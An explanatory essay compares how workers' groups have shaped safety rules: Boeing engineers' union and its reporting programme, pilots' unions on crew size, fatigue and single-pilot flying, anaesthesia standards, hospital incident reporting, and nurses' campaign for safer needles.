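Pilots and controllers operate systems that other people designed. The Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA) represents Boeing engineers and technical staff, who help design the aircraft, so it is the closest counterpart in aviation to a union at an AI lab.

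On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. On 31 January SPEEA, a union representing Boeing engineers, proposed an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) with seats for Boeing, the union and the FAA. *Status report*, by two SPEEA officials (Plunkett and Anderson, 2024), gives the union's side of what followed. Members doubted that Boeing's internal reporting channel, Speak Up, kept them anonymous, and some complained that managers retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. Boeing's counterproposal would have severely restricted the programme and limited what the union and the FAA could see of Speak Up. The company also declined to sign a letter protecting employees who spoke up.

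Submissions to Boeing's Speak Up programme rose by more than 500 percent in the first two months of 2024 compared with a year earlier, according to the company's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024). Boeing attributes the rise to its efforts to encourage reporting, but alarm after the blowout could also have caused it. The figure also doesn't show what Boeing did about the submissions.

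The union's case also mixed safety with other interests. Plunkett and Anderson list decisions to move work away from union sites among the safety problems, including the loss or relocation of more than 60 percent of the union's manufacturing planners in ten years. Planners write and maintain the instructions for building the aircraft, so the concern is plausible, but the union also stood to lose members.

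The union got a written offer in August 2026, more than two and a half years after its proposal. SPEEA's *2026 Prof and Tech Contract Summary* (2026) describes a letter of understanding for a committee of Boeing and the union, "similar to" an ASAP, that would let members raise safety issues without fear of reprisal and work through those issues. The FAA would have no seat. Most of Boeing's engineers have no pilot's licence to lose, so they need the regulator's immunity less than pilots do. But without an FAA inspector, nobody on the committee could take a problem to the regulator as part of the job.

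Members rejected that contract offer on 21 August. They later accepted a better one covering 17,000 people, and the union announced the result on 1 October. SPEEA's parent federation, IFPTE, mentions pay, home working and overtime among the highlights in *SPEEA Negotiations Team Receives Boeing Final Offer*, but not the safety committee. Its account of the vote, *SPEEA Professional Unit and Technical Unit Members Agree to Four-Year Collective Bargaining Agreement*, does not mention the committee either. It is therefore unclear whether the letter was included in the final contracts, and there are no published results to judge it by.

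The engineers do have a more ordinary protection. Boeing's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026), a marked-up version of the August offer for technical staff, bars the company from dismissing or suspending anyone without just cause. The union can take a disputed dismissal to an outside arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. An engineer who lost her job after raising a safety concern could try to get it back this way, but the arbitrator would rule on her dismissal and could not order Boeing to fix the aircraft.

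## Pilots' unions and the rules on crew size, rest and cockpit automation

Pilots' unions face the complaint that their safety demands are also about jobs, because the rules they want on crew size and rest usually make airlines employ more pilots. Boeing's engineers face the same complaint, as do nurses' unions over staffing laws.

In an older dispute at TWA, a federal emergency board described two purposes behind pilots' rules on counting working hours. According to the National Mediation Board's *PEB 142 Report*, the explicit purpose was longer rest, and the "implicit" one was to increase the number of pilots the airline needed and so reduce furloughs (temporary layoffs). The important question for each rule is whether it made flying safer.

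### The third seat

In 1948 American regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off. ALPA had wanted three pilots on large aircraft since 1939, largely because of fatigue, and did not want the third crew member to be a mechanic. It eventually won that dispute with the flight engineers' union, though the American Federation of Labor came close to expelling it for taking other workers' jobs.

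The FAA dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began to judge each aircraft by the crew's workload. It approved the DC-9, and later the Boeing 737, for two pilots. ALPA's policy called for three on new jets, but its *Flying the Line Vol. 2* recounts that members disagreed about whether a third pilot was needed. Delta's pilots agreed to fly the DC-9 with two. After a year, one of them polled everybody flying it, and only two out of 75 wanted a third. United's pilots flew the 737 with three. Their leader knew that a smaller crew would mean huge furloughs. The third pilot had so little to do that the union had to bargain for "meaningful duties".

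John O'Donnell, ALPA's president, later accused a rival at United of planning to trade away the third pilot for something better. By his account, the plan failed because the rival had convinced United's pilots that they needed the third pilot for safety, and they refused to give him up. O'Donnell was not a neutral witness, but the story is plausible, because people can come to believe an argument that their leaders adopted for bargaining.

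Pilots at Wien Air Alaska went on strike for nearly 22 months from May 1977, partly over keeping a third crew member in the cockpit. The presidential board that settled the strike let the airline fly its 737s with two pilots but expressly declined to rule on safety. In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9, for two pilots, and Boeing was planning two-pilot crews for its 757 and 767.

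ALPA picketed the White House and threatened to shut down the country's airlines. "Let's be honest, it was about self-interest," O'Donnell said of the threat ten years later, adding that he had never meant to carry it out. He wanted the incoming president, Ronald Reagan, to appoint a board on crew size, and the two sides reached a deal that averted a walkout on 2 March 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

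### The 1981 task force

Reagan appointed three people on 5 March and gave them 120 days. John McLucas had run the FAA, Fred Drinkwater headed aircraft operations at NASA's Ames centre, and Howard Leaf was the Air Force's inspector general. They held ten days of public hearings, rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights, and borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force who had "no ax to grind".

Most supporters of a third cockpit crew member argued that the extra person added a safety margin when the workload peaked, could watch for other aircraft, and could help if a pilot collapsed. They did not claim that two-pilot jets were unsafe. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had reduced the workload and that a bored third person might distract the other two.

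*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) found problems with the accident statistics on both sides. The FAA had calculated a lower accident rate for two-member crews, but it had applied its own criteria inconsistently. When the task force applied them properly, it excluded another 50 accidents and the advantage disappeared. Boeing also claimed a better record for two-member crews, but most of the accidents showed no sign that crew size had mattered. ALPA had made three-member crews look safer by including turboprops, which had more crew-related accidents, in the two-member group.

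The task force then did its own analysis of 230 accidents involving American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980.

| Accident rate | Two-member crews | Three-member crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

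Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. Two-member crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure than three-member crews but more per hour, because aircraft with three-member crews flew trips about twice as long. The task force preferred the per-departure rate because most accidents happen near airports.

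ALPA's best evidence came from reports to NASA's ASRS. Two-member crews seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-member crews. In 37 percent of the near collisions that three-member crews reported and had noticed in time to avoid, the third person saw the other plane first. The task force did not think this evidence could settle the matter, because the reports were voluntary and often omitted crew size.

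Its members agreed unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They thought the same of the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 as designed. They found the safety records of two- and three-member crews statistically indistinguishable, and concluded that two were "at least as safe". That conclusion is slightly too strong, since failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. But two-member jets had made more than 19 million departures, so a large benefit from a third crew member would probably have been visible. Airline accident rates with two-pilot crews have fallen a long way since then.

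ALPA dropped its demand for a third crew member, though accounts differ about why. ALPA now says it agreed to two-pilot crews only after rigorous testing had proved them safe. WSWS (2021), a socialist news site, lists two-pilot 737s among $75 million in concessions that the union made on 30 July 1981, four weeks after the task force reported. Both accounts may be true. The union's own history treats the outcome as a defeat that at least ended the quarrel among its members.

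### Rest and experience after Colgan Air Flight 3407

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled and crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up instead of lowering it. Inadequate training and fatigue contributed, according to the NTSB's *Closing Remarks before the Airline Pilots Association International Air Safety Forum*, a 2024 speech by the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy.

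In 1994 the NTSB asked the FAA to update its limits on pilots' working hours, and it asked again after a crash in 1995 killed three tired crew members. Pilots' unions also wanted tighter limits. Little happened until the families of the Colgan victims began travelling to Washington to lobby Congress, which in 2010 ordered the FAA to act on fatigue and raised the experience required of airline copilots. The families made delay embarrassing for politicians, while the unions contributed technical knowledge and sat with the airlines on the committee that worked out recommendations for the fatigue rule.

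Under the rule, passenger pilots get at least ten hours off before going on duty, and the length of their working day depends on when it starts and how many flights they make. The committee had recommended stronger standards for cargo pilots as well, and the FAA included them in its draft but left cargo pilots out of the final version in 2012. Homendy says she keeps hearing that cost is the reason.

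The NTSB wrote to the FAA in 2013 to object. Two weeks later a UPS cargo plane crashed in Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots, who were fatigued. The crash only partly supports covering cargo pilots under the rule, because the NTSB attributed the first officer's fatigue partly to how she had used her time off. But the general case is strong, since many cargo pilots fly before dawn, when people are sleepiest. Some have better protection through union contracts. Homendy welcomed those contracts but objected to relying on them because, in her view, a union should not have to choose between better pay and safety.

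Cargo pilots had the support of the unions and the NTSB, but there were no passengers' families to campaign with them. Homendy also described the families of some of the 34 people who died in a fire on a Californian dive boat in 2019. They had no union, and five years later they were still asking the Coast Guard to require safety management systems on passenger vessels. Operators and bereaved families may achieve more together than either can alone, but these are only a few cases, and the rules they wanted differed in cost.

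Pilots' unions had an interest in the fatigue rule, because shorter working hours mean more jobs for pilots. But the NTSB, which has no members to protect, had also wanted new limits for 15 years before the Colgan crash. It is hard to show that the rule has prevented accidents, because fatal airline crashes were already rare before it took effect.

The case for the experience requirement is weaker. Copilots once needed only a commercial licence, which took about 250 hours of flying. The 2010 law required them to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours, although the FAA accepts fewer from military pilots and graduates of approved aviation courses. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, so the requirement would not have kept either out of the cockpit. European airlines hire copilots with a few hundred hours, and their safety record is not obviously worse.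 American passenger airlines had no comparable disaster until the Washington collision of 2025, but the requirement took effect around the same time as better training and new fatigue limits, so nobody can say how much it contributed.

The 1,500-hour requirement also made qualified pilots scarcer, and pay for new copilots at regional airlines later rose steeply. When those airlines asked Congress to let more simulator time count towards the 1,500 hours, ALPA and the Colgan families both opposed the change, and the 2024 aviation law left the requirement alone. The families had no jobs to protect, and neither did the 1981 task force, which recommended that copilots hold the full airline certificate even though it had ruled against ALPA on the third seat. The idea therefore had support outside the union, but that does not make 1,500 the right number.

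### Flying with one pilot

Airbus and Dassault have proposed going from two pilots to one in two stages, according to ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026). In the first, called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would handle the cruise alone on a long flight while the other rested. In the second, one pilot might fly the whole trip with occasional help from the ground. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots.

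European rules require two pilots at the controls of every passenger jet, and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. American rules also require two, and Homendy quoted the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, calling this the "law of the land". To show why it matters, she described a FedEx flight that was landing at Austin in thick fog in February 2023 when a controller cleared a Southwest jet to take off from the same runway. The FedEx first officer glimpsed the other plane and called for the captain to abandon the landing. The captain did so at once, but the two aircraft still came within 160 feet of each other. A lone pilot watching the instruments might well have missed the Southwest jet. But Homendy also said that ground radar, which Austin lacked, would have prevented the near collision.

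*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on a survey of pilots and experiments in two simulators, in which one pilot rested for up to 150 minutes at a time. In one experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Another pilot picked the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the resting pilot came back.

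Waking the second pilot does not immediately restore a crew of two, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. Yet the pilots thought it unrealistic to wait out a fixed recovery period before helping in an emergency. The researchers also found no equipment that detects a pilot's collapse as well as a colleague does. In an older simulator study, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle signs. Healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours, and a pilot alone at the controls cannot leave to do so.

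Crews whose rest the researchers had cut short still handled an engine fire as well as other crews did, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when it started. The manufacturers had not provided details of the systems they planned to install, so the researchers could not judge how well those would work. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots, which is a narrower claim than saying it is dangerous.

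EASA accepted the conclusion in June 2025 and said the idea needed new technology and more research, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). It now plans to develop better cockpit systems for two pilots. It says a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness might reopen the question in the longer term. European pilots think the proposal has stalled only "for the time being", according to FLYER. ALPA said in May 2026 that talks on smaller crews were continuing at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body.

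ALPA credits EASA's decision to "extraordinary pressure" from pilots, who launched a worldwide campaign called "Safety Starts with 2" in March 2023. The campaign may have helped, but the study's findings would have justified the decision without it.

The unions' evidence is mixed. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* cites an FAA and NASA study that found more errors and a "dangerous" workload with one pilot. But Flight Safety Foundation explains that the study measured what pilots contribute to current operations, so it could not test a cockpit designed for one. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* describes another favourite example, the 2010 engine explosion on a Qantas A380. The damaged automation displayed advice to pump fuel into leaking tanks, but the crew ignored it and landed safely. The incident is a good reason to keep people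 in charge, but five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, so it is weak evidence on whether one, two or three are enough.

Pilots' jobs are at stake because the manufacturers want fewer pilots on long flights, which now carry extra ones so that some can sleep. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) calls the plan "profit-driven". Rutten and colleagues expected little saving unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' hours, which suggests that the fight over crew size could become another fight over rest.

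The safety case for two pilots is strong for now, because outside researchers reached the same conclusion and manufacturers have not shown otherwise. The unions go further. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, told an international pilots' conference in April 2026 that "no business case justifies reducing the crew on the flight deck." In 1981 the union had conceded that airliners might one day not need a third crew member, a position that was easier to defend because evidence could change it.

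### Pilots' positions on AI

The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) accept in a joint paper on AI that it can improve decisions, data analysis and safety oversight, according to IFALPA's summary. But they want AI to support pilots rather than replace them, and humans to keep full control and accountability. They also ask for systems whose workings people can understand, protection of personal data, and training that maintains pilots' basic skills.

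EASA asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, from allocating airport terminals to helping pilots decide whether to abandon a landing. Two thirds rejected at least one of them (Berlenga, 2025, *Ethics for AI in Aviation*). That figure includes people who accepted the other seven, so it does not show a rejection of AI in general. On average, respondents had no firm view on whether they would trust or accept the systems, but they were much surer that they wanted all eight regulated.

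Their reasons for refusing included poor performance, invasion of privacy, and threats to safety and to their profession. One of the imagined systems monitored workers' physiological data, and a lone pilot would need similar monitoring in case he fell ill. Rutten and colleagues doubted that pilots would accept intrusive monitoring. Concern for pilots' own interests could therefore block a safety device, and the unions would have to explain why privacy should take priority.

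People with no pilots' jobs to protect also want humans to make the final decisions. About 240 regulators, airline staff, manufacturers and others met in Brussels in the summer of 2026 to discuss AI in safety management. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), they consistently rejected letting AI make the decisions. However, they were discussing the analysis of safety data, where keeping a human in charge is much easier than in a cockpit on a ten-hour flight.

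### What the arbiter added in 1981

Pilots accused of self-interest reply that the companies have money at stake too. McLucas and colleagues agreed, and thought it equally wrong to say that ALPA cared only about jobs or that airlines cared only about profit. They also argued that pilots gain nothing by imposing needless costs that could ruin their employers. This argument is less convincing if every airline bears the same cost, because passengers then pay most of it. That may be one reason ALPA wanted a single policy on the third seat for all its members.

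The task force could check the figures without deciding who was sincere, and it caught mistakes that each side had an incentive to leave uncorrected. It also separated crew size from the other complaints that pilots had attached to it. It rejected the third seat but recommended putting working airline pilots on the FAA's certification teams, speeding up collision-avoidance systems and considering stronger immunity for people who report to ASRS. Although ALPA lost on crew size, it gained a say in how the FAA certifies aircraft.

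Not everyone in the union thought the task force was independent. Tom Ashwood, then ALPA's secretary, called it "a set-up" between O'Donnell and his friend Drew Lewis, the transportation secretary, and said that people knew the result beforehand. O'Donnell did privately doubt that ALPA could win, and an outside ruling let him drop a policy that was splitting the union. But the task force rejected Boeing's claims and corrected the FAA's arithmetic, which it had no need to do if it only wanted to please the government and industry. It also published its analysis, so people who distrusted its members could check their reasoning.

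Its recommendation was also easy to carry out, since the FAA had already approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots and only had to keep that approval in place. The NTSB is an independent body too, but on cargo pilots' rest it was asking the FAA to impose new costs, and it cannot force the FAA to act. After 27 years the FAA replied that it had no plans to end the exemption, and the NTSB closed its recommendation, marking the response "unacceptable".

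## Confidential incident reporting in hospitals

Anaesthetists could write many of their own rules, while pilots had to get theirs from the FAA or Congress. Anaesthetists also began studying their near misses more than twenty years before American hospitals tried to copy NASA's reporting system.

### How anaesthetists set their own standards

In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at a Boston hospital, and his colleagues published a study of what goes wrong under anaesthesia. Earlier research had mostly looked at deaths, but Cooper's team asked anaesthetists to describe mistakes and equipment failures whatever the outcome. *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies* traces this technique to aviation and other fields. In 47 interviews at one teaching hospital, the team collected 359 preventable incidents, of which 82 percent involved human error and 14 percent were outright equipment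 failures. Typically, a breathing tube came loose from the machine, or somebody accidentally changed the gas flow or mixed up two syringes. Poor equipment design contributed to many of the human errors, so telling people to be more careful would not have been enough.

*An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) drew on interviews with 139 doctors and nurse anaesthetists, who described more than 1,000 incidents. The interviews showed which kinds of incident came up repeatedly, but not how often each kind happened, because people were recalling past events.

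Anaesthetists also had a financial reason to act, because their malpractice insurance had become very expensive. *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) describes a "dual crisis" of patient safety and doctors' insurance. Anaesthetists stood to gain from injuring fewer patients, which is an easier interest to defend than the interest of pilots' unions in jobs. In 1982 the television network ABC broadcast a documentary called *The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage*, which *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* lists among the pressures for reform.

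Ellison Pierce, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists in 1984, set up a safety committee and helped organise an international meeting on anaesthetic deaths. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation grew out of that meeting and opened in late 1985. According to its own history, the foundation was independent of the society so that it could discuss accidents openly, though the society and several companies paid for it.

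Meanwhile, a group from Harvard's teaching hospitals had written standards for monitoring patients. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use a device to detect a disconnected breathing circuit. The society adopted national standards within the foundation's first year. *40 Years of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation* (Eichhorn, 2025) calls them the first formal mandatory standards for monitoring during surgery. John Eichhorn had chaired the Harvard group and was also secretary of the society's standards committee and editor of the foundation's newsletter. Because the same few people studied the problem, publicised it and wrote the rules, the findings were very likely to reach someone who could act on them.

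### Whether fewer patients died

Anaesthesia has almost certainly become much safer, but estimates of how safe it is differ enormously.

- *Pediatric Anesthesia Specialty Societies and Multi-Institutional Collaborations* gives a fall from one death in 2,500 to one in 13,000 over 50 years.
- ECRI's *Studies Show Dramatic Improvement in Surgery- and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* (2012) summarises a review of 87 studies in *The Lancet*, in which the rate fell from a high of 357 deaths per million patients to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. That is about one in 29,000.
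- *Surgical Mortality and Type of Anesthesia Provider* (2003) cites estimates as low as one in 200,000 to 300,000.

The estimates vary partly because researchers have to decide which deaths to blame on the anaesthetic. If a patient with a weak heart dies during a long operation, the cause might be the heart, the surgery, the anaesthetic or all three. Zeitlin (1990), in *From the Literature*, a note in the foundation's own newsletter, describes the difficulty of comparing Massachusetts around 1960 and around 1980. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, held anaesthesia up as a model for other specialties. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, then reviewed 35 years of mortality studies to ask whether the model was a "myth".

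The standards' contribution to the fall in deaths is also hard to determine. Zeitlin's comparison suggested that deaths might already have fallen before the foundation existed. In the *Lancet* review, deaths from all causes around the time of surgery fell by 89 percent, almost as much as the 90 percent fall in deaths from anaesthesia. Surgery was improving in many ways, and better monitors would probably have spread to some extent without a rule. The case for the standards rests mainly on how well they matched the incidents Cooper's team had found. For example, an alarm for a disconnected tube addresses a known cause of death.

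The profession's safety record is also used as an argument in a dispute about who does the work. In January 2001 the federal government decided to let states and hospitals choose whether doctors must supervise nurse anaesthetists treating patients on Medicare (the public insurance programme mainly for older people). A new administration withdrew the rule before it took effect, citing "safety issues". The lowest of the three mortality estimates comes from an article about this dispute in the nurse anaesthetists' journal.

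### The attempt to copy aviation

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* urged hospitals to collect incident reports and cited NASA's aviation scheme as an example. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large national hospital network, had already asked NASA for advice in 1997. In May 2000 the two agencies agreed to build a copy of the aviation scheme, called the Patient Safety Reporting System. NASA would receive the reports, and a federal law on the department's quality reviews would keep the reports out of lawsuits.

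When the scheme was new, Connell wrote in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that it was receiving useful reports and should benefit healthcare much as the original had benefited aviation. She didn't say how many reports it had received or how many changes had followed, so her article is better evidence that the design could be copied than that the new scheme worked.

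Most American hospitals got a different arrangement under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Instead of a single receiver like NASA, the law created a category of approved bodies called patient safety organisations, and each hospital can choose one to work with. Suppose a nurse sets a pump to deliver ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner, and a colleague notices and stops it:

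1. The nurse reports the mistake to her hospital, which keeps the report in a system it has set aside for this purpose.
2. The hospital sends the report to its patient safety organisation, which compares it with reports from other hospitals and sends back advice.
3. The organisation can pass on data without names to a national network of databases, where researchers can look for patterns.
4. If the patient sues, the report is privileged, which means his lawyer generally cannot obtain it or use it in court. He can still get the medical record and question the nurse under oath, because the law protects the report and not the facts.

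The law protects hospitals from lawsuits more than it protects nurses from their employers. A hospital cannot legally punish a nurse for reporting a mistake in good faith. But the law does not guarantee that she will be excused for the mistake itself, whereas the FAA often excuses pilots who report theirs. Her employer also knows who she is from the start.

*The Patient Safety Organization Program*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that the programme had helped some hospitals but had "fallen short" on learning at a national scale. Hospitals defined harm in different ways, which made their data hard to combine, and some were reluctant to share it because they doubted that the legal protection would hold. Those doubts are reasonable, because Florida's supreme court ruled in 2017 that patients could obtain reports that state law required hospitals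 to keep, even though a hospital had put them in its protected system.

England's National Reporting and Learning System started in 2003 and collected over 4 million reports in roughly its first 15 years. NASA's aviation reporting system took about 40 years to collect 1.25 million, according to *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, which questions whether hospitals learned much from their reports. England has since replaced its system.

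### How much harm the systems capture

Nobody knows what share of close calls pilots report, but HHS OIG has estimated what share of patient harm hospitals' reporting systems capture. Its reviewers searched the medical records of a random sample of Medicare patients for signs of harm, and doctors confirmed each case. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their systems had recorded those cases.

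| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 780, discharged in October 2008 | 770, discharged in October 2018 |
| Harm events that hospitals answered for | 293 of 302 | 266 of 299 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | none | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that staff had reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. They had filed no report for any of the four patients who bled to death after receiving blood thinners. Staff reported every fall but only one of 17 catheter-related injuries. Falls are sudden, and hospitals train people to report them, whereas catheter infections develop slowly and are common enough to seem normal.

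The hospitals captured only 14 percent of the events that inspectors counted, but this does not mean that staff concealed the rest. The inspectors counted any harm from medical care, including side effects that nobody could have prevented. Administrators thought staff would not have recognised 62 percent of all the events as reportable, often because no one had made an obvious mistake. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. If staff had reported all of those, the hospitals would have captured only 38 percent. None of the 34 hospitals where inspectors interviewed administrators had a list of events that staff must report.

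The apparent improvement since then is hard to interpret because HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* counted an event as captured if it appeared in any surveillance system, and many of those systems do not depend on a nurse or doctor filing a report. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, medical record reviews flagged 54 percent of the captured events and real-time monitoring flagged 40 percent. Hospitals may therefore have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming more willing to report it.

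Some of the reasons hospitals missed events had hardly changed. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that staff did not regard 46 percent of the missed events as harm, and that several hospitals required a report only after serious injury or death. Teaching hospitals missed 62 percent of harm events, compared with 46 percent at other hospitals, possibly because they treat more complicated cases.

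Legal duties to report outside the hospital did not work much better. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) identified 15 captured events that hospitals had to report to the federal government or their state, of which they had reported five. The inspectors could not count reports to patient safety organisations, because those are confidential under the 2005 Act. Auditors had met the same obstacle with the airlines' programmes.

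HHS OIG recommended that hospital inspections prioritize the federal rule requiring hospitals to track harm and prevent it from recurring. The agency that runs Medicare neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation closed in November 2025 without action.

### Why staff, and doctors in particular, do not report

Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 study. They spend more time with patients, so it is natural that they file more than other staff. But doctors often see hazards that nurses do not, such as a misleading scan or a bad choice of operation, and a system that gets few reports from doctors will contain little about these hazards.

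*Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* summarises research on why doctors in particular avoid reporting incidents. They lack time and training, work in places with a poor safety culture, and feel that nothing will improve. Clinicians also fear exposing their own mistakes, and they tend not to report problems they can fix themselves. A nurse who replaces a faulty pump without reporting it protects her own patient, but other wards may still be using the same model.

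Incident reports can sometimes be used against staff. *Sick Children Crying for Help* discusses a study of English incident reports in which "failure to follow protocol" was a frequent cause. It raises the possibility that some of these reports were written by supervisors "writing up" an employee for the personnel file. People who have seen a colleague written up are unlikely to report their own mistakes.

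A doctor's fear of lawsuits is harder to remove than a pilot's fear of the FAA, because a hospital cannot waive a patient's right to sue. Even if the 2005 Act keeps a doctor's report out of court, the patient can still sue over the injury, so filing gives the doctor little of the protection it gives a pilot.

### Carl Macrae's criticism

The psychologist Carl Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that healthcare copied the wrong part of aviation's safety system. Reformers expected a report to work like finding a faulty orange wire in one aircraft, which leads airlines to check every aircraft of that type. That response depends on people whose job is to investigate the wire and get it replaced. Airlines had been investigating accidents for decades before they added incident reports. Hospitals, which had no such history, built databases and encouraged staff to report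 everything.

He compares the result to the 47 filing cabinets of old investigations that British Airways had in 1989, most of them only of historical interest. About a fifth of the 1.7 million English reports he cites were about patients falling. Hospitals treated a rising number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture, though repeated reports of the same kind of event suggest that nobody has fixed the problem. Many hospitals also sent reports to the reporter's own manager, who might filter out bad news or use it to discipline someone.

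Macrae writes of incident reporting that "we collect too much and do too little." He wants hospitals to ask for fewer reports, about more surprising incidents, and to give them to a safety team that is independent of line managers and answers to the board. A report need only say, for example, that a patient got somebody else's medicine, because investigators can find out the rest. Managers should then have to account for what they improved.

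The history of anaesthesia supports Macrae, since Cooper's team started with 47 interviews and the profession ended up with binding standards. But he is too generous to aviation. The FAA failed to act on years of reports about helicopters near Washington, and some airlines could point to few improvements from their reporting programmes. Neglecting the response to reports seems to be a common failure of these systems, and the problem may just be worse in hospitals.

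### The defenders' reply

Huw Williams, Alison Cooper and Andrew Carson-Stevens answered Macrae in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. They had analysed more than 50,000 reports from English and Welsh primary care. They agreed that more reports would not solve the problem, but thought good analysis of the written descriptions could still yield useful lessons. Macrae replied in *Author response* (2015) that such methods could be valuable, but that in many places the focus on data still distracted people from working together on improvements.

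Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, give the fuller defence of incident reporting. Analysts of English reports found that a third of hospital deaths related to patient safety involved poor care of patients whose condition was getting worse, so hospitals know where to look. One Welsh organisation used reports about blood thinners to design an improvement project, and afterwards had fewer delayed discharges and complications. Carson-Stevens and colleagues also argue that ignoring a patient's story of harm is disrespectful, whatever its statistical value.

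The Welsh project is encouraging, but it involved only one organisation. Their other main example, a trial in which pharmacists reduced medication errors in general practice, grew out of broader research and provides less evidence about incident reports. They admit that few evaluations show convincing reductions in harm, that many reports have never been analysed, and that staff become disillusioned when nobody tells them what happened. Both sides also have a stake in the argument. Liam Donaldson was England's chief medical officer when the national system began, and Macrae advised the parliamentary committee that proposed an independent investigator for the health service.

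By 2018 the two sides disagreed less about what was wrong than about whether the databases were worth fixing. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) takes a position in between, arguing that national and local systems have too many reports to handle and that reporting should mainly help each hospital learn from its own reports.

In 2017, England set up an investigator to look into serious healthcare incidents without assigning blame. It keeps what staff tell it confidential in the hope that they will speak freely. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* objects that nobody has shown that this makes care safer, and that it can stop patients and families from learning the whole truth about what happened to them. The second objection rarely applies to pilots' reports to NASA, because most of the events they describe hurt nobody, whereas the patient described in a confidential hospital report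 often has the best claim to read it.

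## Nurses' unions and the laws on staffing and needles

Nurses file most hospital incident reports, but their unions won their two best-known safety rules by going to legislatures. One rule requires American employers to provide safer needles and ask care staff which ones to choose. The other limits how many patients a California hospital can assign to each nurse. Nurses had a personal stake in both, since a contaminated needle can infect them and a lighter workload makes the job easier. There is much stronger evidence that the needle law worked than that the staffing law did.

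### The campaign for safer needles

A nurse pricked by a used needle can contract HIV, hepatitis B or hepatitis C from the patient. The U.S. *Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act* (2000) cites estimates of more than 380,000 injuries a year from contaminated needles and other sharp instruments in American hospitals, and 600,000 to 800,000 across all healthcare. Manufacturers already sold needles that retract or slide into a sheath after use. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention thought safer devices could prevent 62 to 88 percent of the injuries, depending on the device and the procedure.

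Hospitals were slow to buy retracting syringes, partly because they cost about 34 cents each and ordinary ones 7 cents. Those prices come from *Prepared Testimony of Lorraine Thiebaud RN* (2000). Thiebaud was a nurse at San Francisco General Hospital and an officer of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). In 1986 a nurse at her hospital caught HIV from a needle. The union bargained for free antiviral treatment after an injury and confidentiality for anyone who reported one. Reporting became more accurate, but four more workers caught HIV in the next four years.

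Then a colleague accidentally jabbed a medical student with a needle carrying HIV and hepatitis. Three months later she found out that the emergency room stocked a catheter that would have prevented the injury, and that the supply department thought it too expensive for her unit. The union filed a grievance without success, then filed another jointly with the hospital's other unions, collected over 400 signatures in less than 48 hours, and demonstrated outside the building. The hospital switched catheters after a year and set up a committee of staff and managers to choose other devices, though managers lost interest in it after budget cuts.

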